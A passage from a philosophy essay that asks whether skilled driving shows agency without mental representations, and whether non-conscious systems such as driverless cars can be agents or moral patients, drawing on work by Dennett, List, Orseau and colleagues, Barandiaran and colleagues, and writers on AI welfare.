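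Cifuentes also pointed out that, oddly, the theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals concern the real states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After its first action, the agent in the proof can move at random until it succeeds. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need a model of its surroundings. Cifuentes added that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, as drivers usually do.

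### How the theorem applies to skilled coping

Keeping to a lane looks much like the exception. The Nvidia network steered in response to the current picture and had one fixed task, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in it. The same is true of a controller that only keeps a bicycle upright. The exception shows only that such systems don't need a world model, and they may still have one. The networks that Jeon and colleagues studied carried some information about the future anyway.

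Neither result covers a commuter who can drive only from work to home. The journey has too many steps for the exception to apply, and a single goal does not provide the variety of choices that the proof requires. A commuter who can fit in errands in any order and find a way round a closed bridge is much closer to the agents in the theorem. This fits the view that planning, unlike lane-keeping, is *representation-hungry*.

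However, the theorem does not show that flexible drivers have mental representations. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation and with every goal, and an enormous list of separate dispositions would satisfy the theorem as well as a compact map would. Opponents of representations can accept the result and say that the "model" just summarizes what the agent is disposed to do.

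Opponents who give that reply can no longer say that flexible behaviour requires no information about how the world works, because the dispositions themselves contain it. They also have to explain how a driver could acquire so many well-matched dispositions separately. The earlier comparison of 200 dispositions with 30 representations suggests that storing facts and goals separately would be easier, but the theorem does not prove that any driver does so.

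The method of offering choices is also poorly suited to skilled coping. A person could answer the question about skids, but would probably have to stop and think. The answer would show what they can work out by deliberating, and the knowledge behind it might play no part in how they brake at the bend.

### What Waymo's record shows

The experiments on driving networks mostly used simulators or recorded scenes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has tested machine driving on a much larger scale, and its cars have been involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than cars driven by people.

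This is strong evidence that machines can drive well in ordinary traffic. Harry Collins thought that riding in traffic requires an understanding of other people that comes only from living among them. Waymo's cars have not lived among people, yet they usually get through junctions safely. Much of what drivers do in traffic may therefore take less social understanding than he supposed.

Failures show the limits of this competence. Driverless cars have had trouble with road closures and emergency scenes. For example, a car might try to drive around patrol cars that are holding back traffic at a construction closure. Waymo has issued software recalls to correct faults in its cars' driving.

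A patrol car parked across a lane is both an obstacle and an instruction to stop. Most human drivers would understand the instruction even if they had never seen that arrangement before. The car in this example behaves as if the patrol cars were only obstacles. We might expect this kind of mistake from a system that has well-practised responses to stationary vehicles but doesn't understand why these ones are there.

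But the same behaviour could have other causes. The car's software might have registered the closure correctly but given it too little weight in choosing a path, or it might have mistaken the patrol cars for broken-down vehicles. In the second case the car would have misrepresented the scene, which is possible only for something that represents it. Jeon and colleagues could tell a faulty prediction from a faulty plan because they had access to the networks' activity; a crash rate or a report of where a car went is not enough to distinguish them.

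The good record is just as hard to interpret. Waymo's passengers choose their own destinations, so its cars achieve many different multi-step goals. If the theorem's assumptions held on real streets, the cars' dispositions would have to encode a model of those streets. We still could not tell from the record whether the cars consult an internal map or have a vast number of separate responses, or whether there is anything it is like to be one.

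## Whether the argument supports attributing agency to non-conscious systems

Suppose that a driverless car changes lanes as smoothly as a practised commuter, without deliberating and without any experience of doing so. Someone persuaded by the argument from skilled coping may conclude that the car is an agent too. The reasoning would go like this:

1. When the commuter changes lanes without thinking about it, the commuter is exercising agency.
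2. Behavioural dispositions and direct guidance by the road explain the lane change, without any mental representations.
3. So agency does not require mental representations.
4. A non-conscious system could have the same dispositions, and the road could guide it in the same way.
5. So a non-conscious system could be an agent.

Steps 1 and 2 support step 3 if the explanation in step 2 includes everything the action needs. But step 5 does not follow from steps 3 and 4, because agency may require more than dispositions even if it doesn't require representations. Similarly, a car doesn't need a petrol engine, since some cars are electric, but not everything with four wheels and seats is a car. The commuter has much besides dispositions, including a body to keep alive, plans for the evening and conscious experience. The argument therefore needs the further premise that agency requires nothing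 else that a non-conscious system must lack.

Step 4 also makes an unstated assumption. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish narrow dispositional theories of belief and desire from wide ones, like Schwitzgebel's, which include dispositions to have conscious experiences. A commuter about to hit a van is disposed to feel alarm as well as to brake, whereas a non-conscious car could be disposed only to brake. Anyone who says that the two have the same dispositions is assuming that the alarm makes no difference to whether the braking is an action.

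### Acting without attention and acting without consciousness

An unattended movement by a conscious person is different from a movement by something that is never conscious. The commuter is barely aware of changing gear, which makes consciousness look irrelevant to action, but the commuter still sees the road, will probably notice if the gears grind, and wants to get home.

A defender of the argument might answer that a conscious person also digests food without attending to it, yet digestion is not an action. The person is conscious while changing gear and while digesting lunch, so consciousness can't be what makes the first an action and the second not. That is correct, but consciousness might still be a background condition of action. Oxygen doesn't explain why one log is burning and another in the same air is not, but neither log could burn without it.

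Consciousness might contribute to the commuter's driving by letting the commuter notice trouble and take over from habit. Charlton and Starkey's research suggests that concentrating helps drivers react to pedestrians on a familiar road. A machine might get the same benefit from a component that detects errors and switches to a slower, more careful method of control. If driving counts as action because the driver can correct the car, as on Frankfurt's guidance account, it is unclear why that ability would have to involve conscious experience.

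Consciousness might also give the commuter a point of view from which it matters whether the drive goes well. Such a point of view is harder to replace with a component. We can program a car to record a missed exit as an error, but that doesn't show that missing the exit is bad from the car's point of view, or that the car has one.

Agents that are never conscious would be a better test than absent-minded commuters, but people disagree about whether each candidate is an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that a bacterium that moves towards nutrients and away from poisons has basic agency without conscious awareness. This example shows that agency doesn't require consciousness only to readers who think that bacteria literally act.

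Sleepwalking also fails to show whether agency needs awareness or certain cognitive and agentive capacities, because sleep reduces both together. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that sleepwalkers lack free will because they are not in full possession of those capacities. On this view, Kenneth Parks's acquittal reflects the loss of certain abilities, which a non-conscious machine might have.

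### The thermostat objection

If dispositions and direct guidance are enough for agency, thermostats seem to be agents. A thermostat is disposed to switch on the heating when the room gets too cold, and the temperature guides it directly. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) notes that thermostats count as agents on a very broad definition that covers anything that senses and responds to its environment. We could accept this, but then we would learn very little about a driverless car by calling it an agent.

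A defender could reply that agency requires many-sided dispositions, like the ones Ryle thought made up a skill. Ward (2025) gives a version of this condition in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, where a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. If someone leaves a window open, a thermostat keeps the heating on but will not close the window or look for another way to warm the room. A commuter who finds the usual exit closed can take the next one and drive back.

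This condition excludes thermostats, but it makes the argument from skilled coping less useful. Ward thinks robust adaptability suggests that a system has a rich causal model of the world, which makes it more plausible that the system has beliefs and intentions. The theorem proved by Richens and colleagues supports a similar conclusion, although an enormous list of dispositions would also satisfy it. The machines that best meet the condition are therefore the most likely to have representations. They might be agents, but they would be poor examples of agency *without* representations.

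A defender could instead require that a system's goals be its own, or that we can explain its behavior better by its goals than by its mechanism. Each condition comes from a rival account of agency.

### Beliefs and desires as real states or as a way of predicting

On a realist reading, the standard theory of action requires internal states that have the right contents and cause the movement in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an agent must be able to combine those contents in reasoning, and reports that Davidson thought only human agents have the relevant attitudes, because having them requires language. A less demanding realist might ask whether desires explain a creature's behaviour better than drives, which are simpler mechanisms without representational content. A lane-keeping device would fail all of these tests.

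Some artificial systems are much stronger candidates for agency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals. A language model takes the relevant sentences and produces a plan, which determines what the character does. One character, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. The sentences have content and cause behaviour, which is most of what a realist requires. If such a system is a non-conscious agent, its representations make it one, so the argument from skilled coping is not needed to explain its agency.

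A realist may object that the sentences have meaning only because people gave them meaning. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, made this objection to artificial systems generally, and held that real agency in the narrow sense requires content that emerges from the system itself. The objection applies less clearly to the driving networks that Jeon and colleagues probed, since nobody programmed in the activity that predicted where other cars would go.

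Dennett's instrumentalism avoids the question of where content comes from. He distinguished several *stances*, or strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is built. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its maker intended. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them. For Dennett, anything that we can usefully predict in great detail from the intentional stance is an intentional system, whatever is inside it.

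This does not make everything an agent. To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, interpretationists such as Dennett require that beliefs and desires explain a system *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A falling stone does not meet this requirement, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

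Many people find it odd that whether something is an agent should depend on how useful it is to describe it as one. List therefore treats the usefulness of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

List also provides a test for whether an agent's mental states control what it does. A state is a *difference-making cause* of an action if two things are true:

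1. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, the agent would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose a driverless car moves left to take the next exit, which leads to its passenger's destination. Without the goal of taking the exit, it would have stayed in its lane. With that goal, it would have moved left even if the light had been slightly different or the car behind a little closer. The goal therefore passes both parts of the test. The exact pattern of activity in the car's network fails the first part, because a slightly different pattern would have produced the same lane change. So the goal explains the lane change better than the pattern does, even though the pattern is part of how the car changes lanes.

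The test is stronger evidence than mere usefulness because it does not depend on whether we find the network hard to understand. But it requires a state inside the car that we can identify as the goal. If that state can guide the car while the exit is still out of sight, it meets the definition of a representation used here. List, who mainly asks what free will in AI would require, defines beliefs and desires as representations from the start.

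### Comparing agent and device descriptions

Opponents of representations say that dispositions explain skill more economically, but they rarely measure how economical an explanation is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to do so in *Agents and Devices*. They model the same behaviour as the work of a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, and of an "agent", which pursues a goal, then use probability theory to decide which description fits better.

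The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to what is in the square in front of it. This description must specify a response for each of the 24 combinations of four possible moves and six kinds of square. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the four balloons and usually makes one of the best moves for getting there. Both descriptions allow occasional exceptions.

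Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

**P(agent, given the path) = P(path, if agent) / [P(path, if agent) + P(path, if device)]**

In one experiment, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The device description gives this exact path a probability of e^(−18.16), or about 13 in a billion.
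2. The agent description gives it a probability of e^(−11.31), or about 12 in a million. Both numbers are small because the triangle could have taken a great many other paths.
3. The ratio between them is e^(18.16 − 11.31) = e^6.85, or about 940.
4. Since the two descriptions started out equally probable, the odds are now about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. That is a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

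When the triangle instead runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds favor the device description by more than 200 million to 1. They also strongly favor it when the triangle follows the walls. A rule for turning when there is a wall ahead describes that path more simply than a desire to avoid the walls does. A lane-keeping device is much like the triangle that follows walls.

Even a system that only reacts can be easier to describe as an agent than as a mechanism. The "policy network" in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can select a strong move from the current position without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but its goal can be described simply as winning. Similarly, saying that a car is going to the station by the quickest safe route takes far fewer words than listing every turn it would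 make from every street.

The simplest description of a behaviour is therefore not always in terms of dispositions. This is a problem for anyone who appeals to simplicity both to explain driving without representations and to deny that thermostats are agents. Their explanation of driving requires the simplest description of the driver's behaviour to be in terms of dispositions. But to exclude thermostats, they might say that agents are the systems we can describe most simply by their goals. The more clearly a driver counts as an agent by this standard, the weaker the case for describing the driver's behaviour in terms of dispositions instead.

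They could avoid the problem by holding that a system can have a goal without representing it. The comparison is compatible with this, because it uses only behaviour and not anything inside the agent. For the same reason, though, it cannot show whether the goal belongs to the system. In these experiments, the experimenter could choose each of the triangle's moves, so when the triangle went to the magenta balloon, the aim could have been entirely the experimenter's.

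The result also depends on what the observer assumes. In another experiment, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The agent description is far more probable than the device description if it allows for changes of goal, but less probable if it does not. The agent description also has an advantage because the calculation of the best route is not counted against it. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. We can use it to decide how best to describe a driverless car, but that is not quite the same as deciding whether the car acts.

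### Minimal agency and whose goals they are

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, require that goals come from the system itself. On their account, an agent meets three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so that its boundary does not depend on where an observer draws it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
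- **Normativity.** It regulates that interaction according to norms or goals that it generates itself, and it can fail to meet them.

A gas in a container fails the first condition, because only the container holds it together. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the active one. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any of the person's norms. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because the swimming helps keep it alive.

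To make the idea of an active source precise, Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the agent and E for the state of its environment. In simplified form,

**dS/dt = F(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E)**

These equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The asymmetry comes from a further equation,

**Δp = H(S)**

where p stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact. The agent can change p, and the environment usually does not change it in the same way. When a driver changes down, for example, the accelerator begins to affect the car differently. The agent doesn't need to supply the energy for what happens next. A bird that glides on the wind is still acting if it controls its path with slight movements of its wings. It resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver.

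The full definition explains where an agent's norms come from. An agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down if isolated. It adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Because it will fall apart unless it does certain things, it ought to do them for its own sake, whatever an observer wants from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes even minimal agency to require metabolism, and concludes that artificial systems lack it. The original definition, by Barandiaran and colleagues, is broader. They say that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, and that the processes involved could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise points out that the definition's three conditions do not mention life. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence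 and Autonomous Agency*, still ties agency to autonomous systems far from equilibrium, roughly, ones that would run down without a continuing supply of energy.

Present driverless cars fail the broader definition too, even though they help to preserve themselves by avoiding collisions and might even drive to a charger when their batteries are low. A car can survive a month switched off in a garage because its parts don't need one another's activity to last that long, whereas a person whose bodily processes all stopped for a month would be dead.

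If we accept that bacteria are agents, this account supports the conclusion that agents need not be conscious or represent their goals. But it does not let us infer agency from skilled coping alone. A machine could have all of a commuter's driving dispositions and still not be an agent, because it would not maintain itself through what it does.

Longin argues that AI systems meet the three conditions because their hardware or software sets them apart from their surroundings, they use resources to interact with those surroundings, and their programming gives them goals. This satisfies a looser version of the account than that of Barandiaran and colleagues, who explicitly denied that a mechanical structure and a designer's standard of performance are enough for agency, because an agent has to generate its individuality and norms itself.

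Formosa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about machines. They think AI systems only appear to have goals, because these systems operate within objectives that people set in advance. A driverless car has "basic machine autonomy", meaning it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without a person controlling it at the time.

The argument cannot rest only on where a system's objectives come from. A bacterium did not choose to need food, and evolution shaped how it searches for food. If a goal from outside is never a system's own, the bacterium has no goals of its own either. The more promising difference is that the bacterium's existence depends on what it does, so the argument is strongest when it includes the self-maintenance condition.

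More usefully, Longin suggests that agency comes in grades, from minimal agency to intentional action as the standard theory describes it. For a middle grade, he borrows a "minimal theory of mind" that psychologists developed to explain how young children and other primates keep track of what others are doing. A system of this grade links movements to the goals they serve. It also registers where it encountered an object and later acts as if the object were still there.

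A car would show part of this ability if it slowed down for a cyclist who had just disappeared behind a lorry. Whatever registers the cyclist's position guides the car while the cyclist is out of sight, so it is a representation on the definition used here, although Longin presents the middle grade as a way to avoid requiring representations. Grades of agency are a sensible way to describe machines with very different abilities, but they do not show that skill of this grade involves no representations.

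### Three cars that change lanes

Three cars could each move one lane to the left on a motorway. In the first, a commuter who is thinking about work moves over to take the usual exit. The second is a driverless car, which moves over because its passenger's destination lies beyond the exit. The third has a lane-keeping device that holds it between the painted lines, and it moves left only because temporary markings at some roadworks slant that way.

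The table applies each account to these cases. Most of the writers did not discuss lane changes, so the verdicts are based on what they said about agency in general.

| Account | Commuter | Driverless car | Lane-keeping device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions alone | An action | An action, if the car has similar dispositions | An action, of a simpler kind |
| Standard theory, read realistically | An action if an intention or suitable attitudes caused it | An action only if internal states with the right contents caused it | Not an action |
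| Dennett's intentional stance | An action | An action if the car's goals are the best way to predict it | Borderline at most, because a simple rule predicts it as well |
| List | An action if the aim of taking the exit made the difference | An action on the same condition | Probably not, because the position of the lines made the difference |
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent, given a record of enough varied journeys | Agent, given a record of enough varied journeys | Device |
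| Barandiaran and colleagues | An action if it serves norms that the commuter generates | Not an action, because the car does not maintain itself in the required way | Not an action |
| Longin | An action of the highest grade if suitable mental states caused it | An action of at least the minimal grade | An action of the minimal grade |
| Formosa and colleagues | An exercise of agency | Machine autonomy without agency | Not an exercise of agency |

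The driverless car is the most disputed case. Part of the disagreement is about words, since someone can consistently say that the car has a goal in one sense and lacks agency in another. But people also disagree on substance, about whether an agent's inner states matter and whether its goals must arise from its need to keep itself going. Observing more of the car's driving would not settle either question.

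Only the row for dispositions alone counts the car as an agent because it resembles a commuter on autopilot, and that row also counts the lane-keeping device as one. The other accounts that might include the car would do so because it has goals, or because it contains states that function as beliefs and desires. Those accounts would apply in the same way even if the commuter turned out to use representations for every turn of the wheel.

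### Agency and moral status

Being an agent in the general sense, as a bear or perhaps a bacterium is, does not by itself make something a moral patient or a moral agent. A *moral patient* matters morally for its own sake, while a *moral agent* can have duties and be responsible for what it does. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. So even if a driverless car acts, it does not follow that we can harm or wrong it.

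Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that non-conscious systems could have wellbeing, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. Whether they could depends largely on what wellbeing is. On one theory, it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. If pleasure is a felt quality of experience, this theory would probably exclude a system that feels nothing. But most philosophers of wellbeing explain pleasure by attitudes such as desire, and their view might not exclude such a system. On another theory, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, so a non-conscious system could have it if it can have desires.

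Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that bare consciousness does not make the difference between having and lacking wellbeing. They are responding to the objection that nothing can be good or bad for something that is never conscious. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and suppose that it lacks wellbeing. Giving it a single, unchanging experience of a plain white field would make it conscious, but this hardly seems enough to make its satisfied desires start to count towards its wellbeing.

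The example is effective against the view that any experience at all is enough for wellbeing, but less so against the view that wellbeing requires the right experiences, such as caring how one's projects turn out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most philosophers do not think desire or knowledge requires consciousness, so a non-conscious being could have some of the things that make a life go well.

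Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point out that someone's life can improve during dreamless sleep, if something they wanted happens. This example has the same weakness as the absent-minded commuter, because the sleeper is a conscious being whose consciousness has temporarily lapsed. A critic can say that wellbeing requires only the *capacity* for consciousness, which the sleeper has. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this view unattractive, because a being could have that capacity and never use it.

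Even if the argument is right, skilled coping is weak grounds for attributing wellbeing to a system. On one version of the desire theory, something contributes to someone's wellbeing only if they are genuinely attracted to it, not merely disposed to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system might be genuinely attracted to an action when reasoning towards its goals leads it to act. Rote habit would then not count. They also place self-driving cars considerably further from adult humans than systems like the Smallville characters, because the cars represent less and can do fewer kinds of thing. They think that whether the cars have beliefs or desires at all depends on which theory of those states is correct.

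Long and colleagues likewise base their case on more demanding kinds of agency. They distinguish three levels that might make something a moral patient even without consciousness:

- **Intentional agency** is the capacity to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. It might matter morally because others can satisfy or frustrate the agent's desires.
- **Reflective agency** adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, as when someone wants to stop wanting a cigarette.
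- **Rational agency** adds the ability to judge whether those attitudes are justified and to adopt principles. On some views, beings who can make agreements with one another on this basis deserve a special kind of respect.

The argument from skilled coping concerns agency below all three levels that Long and colleagues define. Even the lowest, intentional agency, requires mental states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do. If the argument showed that a machine acts without such states, their case for moral status would not cover that machine.

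Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will become moral patients in the near future, though they do not claim that any system is one. They also argue that people could do serious harm by neglecting systems that matter or by making sacrifices for systems that do not. They leave open whether beliefs and desires require consciousness. If beliefs and desires do require it, a non-conscious system cannot have even intentional agency.

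Formosa and colleagues think that only conscious beings can be moral patients, because a being's interests give rise to duties towards it only if it can consciously register that someone has promoted or frustrated them. They imagine a being like a Vulcan from *Star Trek* that feels neither pleasure nor pain but is consciously aware when its interests are frustrated. On their view, we could wrong such a being, but not a system that is aware of nothing.

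They also suggest that a future non-conscious system might weigh moral principles well enough to count as a limited kind of moral agent. It would then have duties to others, although nobody could have duties to it. They acknowledge that their condition needs more defence, partly because some people think ecosystems matter morally for their own sake.

Suppose someone scratches a parked driverless car out of spite. Formosa and colleagues' view implies that this wrongs only the owner, however well the car drives. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would first ask whether the car has desires that the scratch could frustrate, and its skill at staying in lane is not enough to answer that.
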